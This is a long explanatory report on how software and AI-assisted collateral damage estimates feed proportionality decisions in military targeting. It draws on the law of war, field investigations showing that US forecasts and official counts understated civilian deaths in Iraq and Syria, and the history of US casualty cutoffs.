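# AI and civilian-harm estimates in military targeting when the institution wants fewer limits

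## What does the law ask of a commander who expects to kill civilians?

Before many air strikes, military staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage the strike will cause. A commander reads it and decides whether to go ahead. Software, some of which uses artificial intelligence, now finds and ranks targets, suggests weapons and helps with the forecast. Israel's campaign in Gaza and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran have brought such software to public attention. The armed forces that use it often want to strike faster and with fewer restrictions, so it matters how accurate the forecasts are and how carefully people read them.

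The law of war allows an armed force to attack a military target even when it expects civilians nearby to die, provided that the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. This limit is called proportionality.

### The proportionality rule

The rule is written down in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if it fails this test, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that it will fail. Lawyers call the civilian deaths, injuries and damage "incidental harm" because the attacker is aiming at something else.

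Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Protocol, but both accept that custom, the law that grows out of the consistent practice of states, binds them to rules close to the Protocol's. Wright (2012), who had served as a US Army legal adviser in Iraq, noted in *'Excessive' ambiguity* that the United States treats most of the Protocol's provisions as binding custom. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker who was careful not to speak for the Israeli military agreed that custom requires certain precautions but added that states dispute their exact scope and phrasing. The Protocol's wording is still the usual starting point, and three of its terms matter most.

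The word "expected" makes the proportionality rule depend on foresight. A strike may be lawful even if it kills forty people whom nobody could have known about, and may be unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) reads "expected" as "reasonably foreseeable", meaning what a reasonable person in the planner's place should have foreseen. That standard includes information the planner could reasonably have obtained from all sources, as well as what the planner had, so a commander cannot escape the rule by not looking. Foreseeable harm counts even if it is improbable, though a low likelihood reduces the weight it gets. Indirect harm counts too. If bombing a power station stops a water treatment plant and people fall ill, the illness counts as long as each step in the chain was foreseeable.

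The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct". The gain has to be military, which rules out political benefits and the weakening of civilian morale. It also has to come from the attack itself, and a planner should discount it by the chance that the attack will not achieve it. There is disagreement about how far ahead a planner may look. The commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes and helps to develop this body of law, excludes gains that would appear only in the long term. US policy counts gains that may arise in the future in the light of related actions, which Wright considers out of line with the prevailing norm.

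Many states, including the United States and Israel, also measure the advantage from the attack "as a whole". Destroying one anti-aircraft site may be worth little unless the neighbouring sites are destroyed too. Gillard accepts this but insists that a planner who credits a strike with the value of a whole set of strikes must also count the civilian harm from the whole set.

"Excessive" is the hardest term to apply because the law gives no number, ratio or formula for it. In 2007 Wright asked a panel of three specialists, one of them a senior legal planner from the Israeli military, whether there was any consensus on its meaning. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience", through "clearly unreasonable", to plain "unreasonable". Military manuals offer easy cases at the extremes. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition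 depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. Small changes to the facts make the judgment less certain. When a NATO aircraft in Afghanistan dropped two 500-pound bombs on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, the German federal prosecutor concluded in 2010 that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate, partly because a regional Taliban commander was there.

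Experts who agree on the rule can still disagree about a case because they expect the strike to have different effects. At a 2016 meeting that the ICRC held with Université Laval, participants considered a strike on an enemy commander at a post on the ground floor of a building with 20 to 30 civilians inside. The scenario's premise was that a strike with precision-guided weapons would be excessive. One expert agreed. Another pointed out that some armed forces can now hit a single apartment and leave the rest of the building standing, in which case the strike might have been proportionate. The two disagreed about what the weapon would do, which a collateral damage estimate is meant to predict.

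### The reasonable commander

The test for assessing a commander's judgement comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Later authorities, including Israel's foreign ministry, replaced "person" with "commander". Gillard points out that the test grew out of criminal trials but thinks it is a fair guide to the rule in general.

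A commander's decision is judged on what was known or knowable beforehand, and the commander's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. Gillard describes "excessive" as a wide standard but not an indeterminate one, and a commander who gathers the information and decides in good faith has a fairly broad margin of judgment.

Very few courts have considered where that margin ends. The few cases were prosecutions, in which the court had to decide whether the harm was *clearly* excessive, and Gillard finds no meaningful guidance in them on the ordinary rule. In practice, the attacker's own commander and staff are nearly always the only people who apply that rule.

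Any numerical threshold for civilian deaths comes from policy, not law. A casualty cutoff, for instance, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. A strike can still be disproportionate below the cutoff or lawful above it. Policy can also be much stricter than the law. In 2010, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan told commanders to approve an air strike only after determining that no civilians were present. An institution can remove limits it set as policy without any change in the law.

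### Verifying the target and taking precautions

Proportionality comes after other legal questions. The ICRC's online casebook first covers whether the weapon and tactic are lawful, then whether the target is, and only then the incidental effect on civilians. Article 57 follows the same order. Before weighing civilian harm against military advantage, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Many states define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including both humanitarian and military considerations, and Israel accepts this definition.

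The duty of precaution applies even to a strike that would pass the proportionality test. If a smaller bomb would do the same job and kill two civilians instead of ten, a commander can't justify using the larger one on the grounds that ten deaths would not have been excessive.

Verifying a target requires deciding how much certainty is enough. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires planners to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use. US forces use the term "positive identification" for the required degree of certainty that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating that certainty as one particular threshold because armed forces do not target that way in practice.

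Suppose an analyst mistakes a school for a barracks. The staff then count the people inside as soldiers and those in the surrounding streets as civilians. The commander weighs the value of destroying a barracks against the risk to those civilians, and may reach a decision that would be sensible if the building were a barracks. But this is not a true proportionality judgement, because the rule covers only harm from an attack on a military target. The school was not a military target, so there was no military advantage to weigh.

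The Galić case shows the confusion that can follow. Shells hit a football match in a car park where about 200 people were present, many of them children. Witnesses estimated that soldiers made up 20 to 50 per cent of the players and spectators. The trial judges called the expected harm excessive, but they also found no sign that the attackers knew any soldiers were there. Gillard observes that this finding made the weighing irrelevant. The weighing is also irrelevant in the case of the imaginary school, where better verification might have saved people but better modelling of the blast would not have.

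### From nomination to review

The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides targeting into six phases. Other armed forces divide it differently, but the tasks are much the same. One example of a possible target is a suspected rocket workshop on the ground floor of an apartment building.

Targeting starts with the commander, who sets objectives and priorities before anyone has identified the workshop. This guidance also covers restrictions on munitions, restricted targets and the no-strike list, which is a database of protected places such as hospitals and schools (Joint Targeting School, 2017). Intelligence analysts then study what the workshop does for the enemy, how it is built and how close civilians live to it. One of the component forces, often the air component, nominates it as a target, and intelligence staff validate the nomination. Most of the duty to verify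 falls at this stage.

Next, weapons planners look for a munition that will destroy the workshop. The collateral damage estimate comes at this stage because the harm depends on the weapon as well as the building and the people in it. If the estimate is high, the planners can carry out the duty of precaution by trying a smaller bomb, a different angle or a different hour. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites, but none of them decides whether to strike. Wright, who was the lawyer for a division headquarters in Iraq, found that the job required knowledge beyond what army lawyers learned in training, and that standards and institutional support were insufficient even though everyone acted in good faith.

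The estimate then goes to the commander with the rest of the file. The commander still has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, because a forecast of six deaths doesn't settle that. If the commander approves the strike, a unit plans the mission and carries it out, but must stop if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm becomes excessive. A battle damage assessment then reviews what the strike hit and with what effect. The doctrine describes this last phase as a check on effectiveness, such as whether the workshop is gone. Somebody also has to find out whether the family upstairs is alive.

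All this describes a deliberate strike, on a target that the staff know about and have planned for. A dynamic strike is on a target that appears during operations, usually within the current 24-hour cycle, and the staff may have hours or only minutes to assess it. The same legal rules apply, but the commander can reasonably be expected to have less information, and fewer precautions are feasible. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which contains the detailed US procedures for such strikes, has restricted distribution, so outsiders know less about them than about deliberate strikes.

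Commanders can use software at almost every step. A decision-support system finds, ranks or assesses targets for the person who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs of such systems into descriptions, predictions and recommendations. Older systems follow hand-written rules, while AI-enabled ones use methods such as machine learning and large language models. In the workshop case, a system might flag the building because its pattern of visitors resembles that of known workshops. It might also propose the munition, map the water and power lines for the harm estimate, track a wanted person to the door, or compare images from before and after the strike.

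An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on its output. How far a commander may rely on that output when making a legal judgement is unsettled.

### Institutional pressure

Institutional pressure here means a demand for speed, volume or fewer restrictions that reaches the people who run or read the estimate. It doesn't require anyone to give an illegal order. A headquarters might want a hundred new targets a day from analysts who can properly study ten. It might give the lawyer five minutes with each file, or raise the casualty cutoff so that fewer strikes go to a senior officer. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed lets more attacks go ahead before better information about the target arrives. Combined with too much trust in the machine, speed can also reduce the person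 in charge to passively approving its recommendations.

The legal standards restrain an institution that wants fewer limits less than one might hope, because they depend on circumstances. The time available helps determine what an attacker could have foreseen, and military considerations help determine what was feasible. As states and commentators usually word them, neither standard distinguishes between haste forced by the enemy and haste chosen by the commander's own headquarters. Gillard, however, holds attackers to the information they could reasonably be expected to have, as well as the information they had. A force that has cut its analysts could hardly plead that the facts those analysts would have found were out of reach. But a court would consider that argument only after the strike, and courts have hardly ever heard a case of this kind. On the day of the strike, the commander has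 the estimate the staff were able to make and only as much time to question it as the institution allows.

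## How far do the estimates miss the harm that follows?

A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, found that the US military had never tested its formal estimates by comparing them, across many strikes, with counts of the dead at each site, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. A commander told that a strike should kill no civilians would need that comparison to know how often such forecasts have been right.

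The available evidence conflicts. Official figures for planned strikes suggest the method works very well, but reporters who visited bombed towns found civilian deaths far more often than the military did. The difference is partly due to the kind of strike. For a planned strike, US analysts calculate expected casualties using people's usual movements around the target, the population density, the type of building and the weapon. For a dynamic strike, the staff may only have time to look at a video feed and judge whether civilians are there.

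### The official figures

The law professor Gregory McNeal reports the most favourable numbers in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, which describes the US method using public documents and interviews. The method aims to keep the chance of killing or seriously wounding a non-combatant below 10 per cent. McNeal found that fewer than 1 per cent of the planned operations that followed it caused any collateral damage. He attributed 70 per cent of those cases to failures of positive identification, 22 per cent to weapon malfunctions, and only 8 per cent to a commander knowingly accepting the harm as proportionate.

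Taken at face value, these figures mean that fewer than one planned strike in a thousand caused civilian harm that a commander had decided to accept, and that when civilians were harmed, the estimate had nearly always failed to forecast that harm.

The 1 per cent figure is hard to weigh because McNeal does not say in the key findings who counted the casualties, over what period or how. McNeal also acknowledges that combat conditions sometimes prevent staff from following the process at all.

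The method of counting matters because aerial video can miss civilian casualties. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a study Congress ordered from the research organisation RAND, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) cite evidence from Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, assessors who relied on aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators later found on the ground. Those cases were probably not typical, since something must have prompted a ground investigation. But if video-based counts missed civilian harm at that rate, a campaign that harmed civilians in 10 per cent of its strikes would appear to have harmed them in about 1 per cent.

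### A ground survey in northern Iraq

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal counted civilian deaths from air strikes in a way the military had not. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes carried out during Islamic State's rule in three places: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and the crowded Aden neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images from before and after, and went door to door to map which buildings Islamic State had used. They then checked each allegation of civilian deaths with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

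Both the Iraqi air force and the US-led coalition had bombed these places, so Khan and Gopal also had to work out who was responsible. Air force analysts at the coalition's base in Qatar compared the 103 locations with their own strike log. They classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log had an entry within 50 metres, and 30 sites met that test. Six of the 30 strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 people. When Khan and Gopal widened the radius to 600 metres, they had 65 strikes, 15 of which had together killed at least 54 civilians. Either way, about one strike in five had killed civilians. In the coalition's own data for Iraq, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes had done so, or one in 157.

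The survey's rate is 31 times the official one, but that multiple shouldn't be applied to the whole war because all three places surveyed were settlements, whereas the coalition's total covers the entire country. The two rates may also use different units. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, can count several attacks in roughly the same place as one strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Airstrikes Iraq and Syria Versus Drone Strikes Pakistan, Yemen, and Somalia*. It once counted the destruction of 283 oil trucks as one strike.

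Other features of the survey probably made its result too low. It left out western Mosul, where the civilian toll may have been the worst of the war, and every strike after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in aircraft. The official log also had gaps. The nearest strike it recorded to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit.

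Stephen Townsend, a general who had commanded the coalition, argued in September 2017 that critics vastly inflated civilian casualties because they relied on scant information from questionable sources. That is a fair concern about counts compiled from news reports and social media, but it applies much less to a survey by two reporters who visited the bombed sites with the coordinates. Three weeks after the survey appeared, the coalition had not responded publicly, according to Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes.

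The survey compares deaths on the ground with the coalition's count after the strikes. Khan and Gopal did not have the forecasts made beforehand, and a staff might correctly predict three deaths and then fail to record them. Where the strikes landed still offers a clue about the forecasts. Around a third of the deadly strikes hit close to a real Islamic State target, the situation collateral damage estimates are designed for. In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal could find no such target nearby.

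### The Pentagon's casualty files

After years of information requests and lawsuits, the New York Times obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan (2021) analysed them and visited the sites of 60 of the 216 cases that the military had judged credible. At 35 of these sites, Khan was able to find the exact point of impact and talk to survivors.

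The files generally draw on the information staff had before the strike, including the casualty estimate, so they sometimes allow a direct comparison between the estimate and the harm that followed. In January 2017 the coalition bombed a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul that analysts had assessed as a headquarters for foreign fighters. The staff had planned the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties. The strike killed 16 civilians in what turned out to be family homes. The military then dismissed an allegation of civilian deaths based on 82 seconds of video, and acknowledged the deaths only in 2020.

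The largest gap Khan documented was at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 a special operations force bombed three sites that it believed were staging areas with no civilians present, and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. Khan went there, collected names and concluded that more than 120 villagers had been killed while sheltering in four houses.

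Such cases cannot give a failure rate, because the files cover only strikes that somebody had reported for harming civilians and omit those that went as forecast. They are more useful for showing how forecasts fail, and two of the strikes are documented well enough to follow from planning to aftermath.

### Hawija, 2015

In the spring of 2015, American planners prepared a night strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the industrial district of Hawija, north of Baghdad. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes expected to kill no civilians. Occupied apartment buildings ringed the area, but the planners assessed that the nearest object of civilian concern was a shed. Khan, drawing on the military's investigation, recounts that they repeatedly revised the choice of munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths.

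The aircraft attacked on the night of 2 June. The explosives in the factory detonated, producing a shock wave visible on video more than 750 feet (about 230 metres) from the target. Dozens of displaced families who could not afford rent had been squatting in abandoned houses around the industrial zone. Khadijah Yaseen's family had gone to sleep outside because the night was hot, and three of her grandchildren died. According to the military's investigation, as many as 70 civilians died.

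The planners had missed the squatters and badly underestimated the secondary explosion, although a large one was a realistic possibility at a car-bomb factory. In the US process that Khan describes, the approving officer weighs the danger of secondary blasts alongside the computer's estimate. The estimate of zero could therefore have been a reasonable forecast of the harm from the bombs alone but a very poor forecast of the harm from the whole strike.

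The case became a scandal in the Netherlands after it emerged that the defence minister had worked to suppress the investigation's findings. In its January 2025 report, a Dutch commission of inquiry criticised the country's heavy reliance on American information about the target.

### Al-Jadida, 2017

On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in the al-Jadida neighbourhood of western Mosul were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The coalition dropped a guided bomb of just over 500 pounds, with a delayed fuse, and killed the snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building. More than 100 civilians sheltering there died.

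In this case the staff had not made even an informal estimate for the building just before the strike. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved it, gave two reasons in documents that Defense Daily examined: the threat to the Iraqi troops was immediate, and earlier analysis of civilian movements had indicated a low probability of civilians inside. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the information available beforehand conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high.

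The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson did not know about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had known. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of casualty algorithms, told Defense Daily that the deaths were foreseeable from the military's own earlier assessment and from the logic of urban warfare. He called the strike negligent and disproportionate.

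Under Gillard's standard of reasonable foresight, Richardson's ignorance is not decisive. After two days without video, in a crowded district during a battle, there was reason to doubt an older finding that the building was probably empty. But the Iraqi troops were in immediate danger, which limited the feasible precautions.

A different weapon might have reduced the risk. The options the strike director listed included a smaller bomb and low-collateral versions of the larger one, but he or she said the targeting cell usually saved the low-collateral bombs for strikes on protected buildings such as schools and hospitals. Because there were explosives inside the building, nobody can be sure a smaller blast would have spared the people below.

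### Where the errors come from

Khan sorted the credible cases in the Pentagon's files by cause and did the same for the visited sites. The categories overlap because a strike like the one in Hawija can go wrong in more than one way.

| What went wrong | Pentagon files | Sites Khan visited |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
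| The attackers did not detect civilians who were there | About 20% of cases, slightly less of the casualties | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |
| The strike set off a secondary explosion | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The most common problem in the files is that someone walks or drives into view in the last seconds before impact, but these incidents usually kill only one or two people each. Officials tend to describe these deaths as unavoidable. Khan argues that a wider camera view or a second drone would have prevented many of them, though drones were in short supply. A better model of the bomb's effects would not have prevented these deaths.

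Undetected civilians account for far more of the deaths at the sites Khan visited. Analysts sometimes judged an area clear after scanning it for 11 seconds. Aerial video does not show people indoors, under trees or beneath the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. In Ramadi in 2015, a team mistook a child for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging into a building. Reviewers recognised the child only later, on a 62-inch screen.

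Longer surveillance would not have corrected every mistake, because some analysts also misunderstood how people behave in a war. Neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, as they did at Tokhar, but several files cite the belief that residents leave their homes when they hear aircraft. This crowding makes occupancy figures dangerously misleading. If ten houses normally hold six people each and everyone moves into one of them, an estimate of six per house is too high for nine of the houses and too low by 54 for the tenth.

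Secondary explosions are partly predictable. At the sites Khan visited, at least half of the strikes that set off secondary explosions involved a target like a power station or a bomb factory, where planners could have anticipated one. Khan and Gopal had already described an April 2015 strike on an electrical substation in Aden that engulfed the street and killed at least 18 civilians. At al-Jadida, however, the coalition did not know that the explosives were there.

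### When the target is wrong

As with the imaginary school taken for a barracks, a better estimate cannot correct a mistake about the target itself. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the home of Basim Razzo, an account manager in eastern Mosul, and his brother's house next door. Both bombs landed exactly where the crews aimed them, and they killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted the video online as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. An internal assessment the following month found it more likely than not that civilians had died, but the coalition left them out of its public tally until Khan and Gopal raised the case.

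In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, Lewis and a colleague cited research that found misidentification to be one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations. They added that US military reports would probably undercount it systematically with few troops on the ground. If nobody visits the site, civilians mistaken for enemy fighters stay in the records as fighters, and the strike counts as a success.

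That helps to explain why the figures for misidentification vary so much, from 4 per cent in the Pentagon's files to 17 per cent at the sites Khan visited and 70 per cent in McNeal's account. The figures also cover different sets of strikes. McNeal's covers harm from planned operations that went through the full process. Staff in those operations have time to reduce other harm by choosing a smaller bomb or a quieter hour, so mistakes about the target should make up more of what remains. The Pentagon's files include many hurried strikes and many cases of harm to passers-by. None of the three figures is reliable for air strikes in general, but the 4 per cent is the least believable because it depends most on the attackers noticing their own mistakes.

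Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones, and often attributed it to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In November 2016, a special operations team investigating a suspected explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. The team bombed a truck that had left the compound, treated the secondary explosions as further proof, and got approval to hit three buildings. After reports of civilian deaths appeared online, the military reviewed the strike, and its findings contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence.

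### Why official and independent counts disagree

Outsiders seldom have either the forecast or the outcome figures, and a comparison requires both. The Pentagon classifies its instruction on how to make the estimates and redacted parts of the files it released. In one case it redacted the number of men, women and children that observers had reported in a building. Investigators checking outcomes visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The military says hostile territory often makes such visits impossible.

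The lack of visits skews the official record towards small incidents, because aircraft sensors are good at spotting one or two people in the open or in a vehicle but poor at finding thirty under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a Joint Staff review of 191 credible incidents in the war against Islamic State. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them, but reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties.

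Standards of proof add to the gap. Officially, the military accepts a report as credible if it is more likely than not that a US or coalition strike harmed civilians. McNerney and colleagues found that, for strikes on buildings, assessors often demanded more. They rejected reports when military imagery showed no casualties, even though such imagery could not have shown any. In March 2017, for example, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, believing that 30 fighters were using it. The military first judged reports of civilian deaths not credible, but reversed its finding after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and established that civilians had been living there.

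Outside groups also have weaknesses. They generally cannot see strike logs, so they may blame the wrong air force, and those that work remotely depend on the quality of local reporting. The resulting gaps between military and outside estimates are large. For Syria in 2019, the US military estimated that it had killed 21 civilians, while outside estimates ran from 490 to 1,118. For Afghanistan that year, the military estimated 108 and outside groups 559. For the 2017 battle for Raqqa, the coalition acknowledged 178 civilian deaths, while outside groups estimated as many as 1,600, Courthouse News reported.

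Khan found that where the military had accepted a case after journalists or aid groups investigated on the ground, its death toll roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases Khan visited, the toll was nearly double what the military had acknowledged. The true toll is probably well above the official counts, though Khan's fieldwork cannot show how close it comes to the highest outside counts.

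RAND's separate study of Raqqa blamed conditions in the city and a lack of good intelligence for most of the civilian casualties. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) stresses that the researchers did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. But RAND concluded that military leaders too often lacked a complete picture of the city and too often dismissed reports of civilian deaths, according to a summary republished as *Civilian Casualties* by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently.

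People can also disagree about who was a civilian even when they agree on how many died. The Obama administration reported between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from 473 strikes outside conventional war zones from 2009 to 2015. The journalist Charlie Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, noted that two of those strikes seemed to account for the entire lower figure. One had killed 41 members of a Bedouin tribe in Yemen who were camped beside a militant base and sold food to the militants. Savage wondered whether the Pentagon had left such people out of the civilian count because it considered them part of the enemy force. The Pentagon replied that it counts people who only provide services to an armed group as non-combatants, which left the low total unexplained.

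Both kinds of disagreement appear again in the Pentagon's report on its 2025 operations, which it gave to Congress in 2026 but did not publish. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), citing two unnamed officials, reports that the Pentagon found US strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians and wounded almost 250. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 dead and 467 injured. This gap is much narrower than the one for Syria in 2019, and it may shrink further because 15 attacks were still under review.

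The report also found that no civilians had died in the American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025. The administration calls all of the dead "narcoterrorists" but has offered no evidence, so the finding of zero civilian deaths depends on that classification. In May, the military told the Senate that it had one active civilian casualty investigation from the 2026 war with Iran, into the strike on a school in Minab. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire.

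### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Lewis proposes calibrating the estimates by examining a large set of past strikes, finding the situations in which the forecasts were consistently too low or too high, and adjusting the method. Lewis co-wrote a study for the Joint Staff that recommended this in 2010, and the 2018 study repeated the advice. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on structures were a systematic problem because they kept causing casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them. The Pentagon has required its planners to use a software tool called DCiDE to make the estimates, but as of early 2021 it had released nothing on how well the tool worked. Lewis explained the inaction by saying that no office was responsible for such work and nobody had set aside money for it.

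Calibration would not necessarily make strikes rarer. The 2018 study noted that the method might overestimate harm in some situations, and that correcting this would give commanders more freedom to attack. Lewis has also complained that the military uses its precise weapons to carry out attacks it could not have attempted before, instead of using them to lower the risk to civilians.

The Joint Chiefs took a step towards calibration in 2019, when they required a collateral damage assessment after a strike, in which analysts compare the damage with the forecast. McNerney and colleagues found that, in practice, analysts do this when the initial review of the strike has already noted some collateral damage. Anyone who calibrated the method on those results would be relying on harm that cameras can see, and would count many of the worst failures as accurate forecasts of zero harm.

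The records are also poor. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept their data on separate spreadsheets, and an official who had to fly to another country to review video of a strike. McNerney and colleagues proposed that units file a short standard report, preferably within 24 hours, on any strike suspected of harming civilians. The report would record whether the staff had anticipated the harm and whether the cause was a mistaken target or the weapon's effects on people nearby. US Special Operations Command already had a system that linked each strike's estimate to later evidence, including allegations from outside groups. The researchers saw it as a possible model for the rest of the military, but expected it to be hard to extend to a large war.

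## How are casualty limits set, raised and bypassed?

From the early years of the war in Afghanistan until 2018, the US military used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" to decide how senior an officer had to approve a strike. A sufficiently senior commander could still approve a strike above the cutoff.

### From Mullah Omar to the war against Islamic State

The cutoff grew out of a blocked strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, the operators of an armed Predator drone saw him walking to his car in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, the air force officer who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove off, and the Americans never caught him.

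Several months later US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says the purpose was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and other "second guessers" who could now watch a drone's video from another continent. If the limit was six and the staff estimated four, the commander could go ahead. This account comes from one participant, who resented the lawyers' role. If it is right, the limits began as a way of getting strikes approved.

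Marc Garlasco was the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He explained in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed the personal approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, or President George W. Bush. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes Garlasco saying that up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem". It also cites the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who found that officials almost always gave permission above that level. Senator John Kerry, in a question reproduced in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), put the threshold at 50 and the number of strikes Rumsfeld had approved at more than 50. Garlasco worked with the rule, so 30 is more likely to be right. The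 forecasts were crude because Garlasco's team estimated who lived near a target from old census figures.

The limits in Afghanistan later became much tighter, and by 2010 commanders had to determine that no civilians were present before approving an air strike. The war against Islamic State also began with tight limits. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of the coalition, recalled that the cutoff might be 30 for a target like Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. The military wrote the zero standard as "NCV = 0", according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. Investigators concluded that a strike at Hatra in Iraq had violated it. Because a cutoff applies only to forecast deaths, a strike that kills civilians may have met it on an honest forecast.

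The cutoff of zero was also flexible in practice. When Gersten expected a strike to need a cutoff of 14 or 15, he called his superior, Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command instead. Gersten then woke its commander, Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100".

In October 2015 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, announced a more aggressive strategy of retaking Ramadi, mounting more raids and putting pressure on Raqqa. The following April, *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) described a greater tolerance for civilian deaths, which fitted that strategy. Defense Daily dates the general relaxation of the rules to the end of 2016.

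The Pentagon then dropped the cutoff altogether, so its doctrine no longer ties a number of expected deaths to a level of approval. The Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) dates the edition of the estimation instruction that left it out to 9 April 2018. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, later told Defense Daily that the military had found cutoffs neither effective nor useful. The forecasts continued, and a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists a casualty estimation worksheet among the course materials.

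### The case for a number and the case against

A cutoff makes commanders more consistent. Two officers who each receive a forecast of 12 deaths must refer the strike to the same level of command, however bold or cautious they are. It also gives a junior officer a reason to stop when troops on the radio are demanding an airstrike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch values it as a "forcing mechanism", because leaders have to discuss before a campaign starts how many deaths they would accept. Chris Woods of Airwars argued that forces that fight from the air are too far from the population to do without such a check, and that civilian harm falls when the cutoff is lowered. The link between the cutoff and civilian harm is plausible but hard to establish from the war against Islamic State, because the looser rules coincided with the battles for large cities.

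Some critics object to low limits rather than to limits in general. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He also argued that it would reward an enemy for hiding among civilians. Gersten objects to any limit fixed in advance, arguing that it cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat and that commanders spend their careers learning to make that judgement.

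Garlasco's doubts concern the forecast. If nobody compares predicted deaths with actual ones, a threshold applied to the prediction does little good.

Commanders can also come to treat a casualty cutoff as an allowance. Twenty deaths might be excessive for a minor target, but with a cutoff of 30, it is easier to check that 20 is below the cutoff than to judge whether 20 is excessive. According to Gersten's account of the 2002 conference, the number was intended to be used this way, to let commanders tell the lawyers to stand down. Setting lower cutoffs for less important targets reduces the problem but leaves the same temptation at each level.

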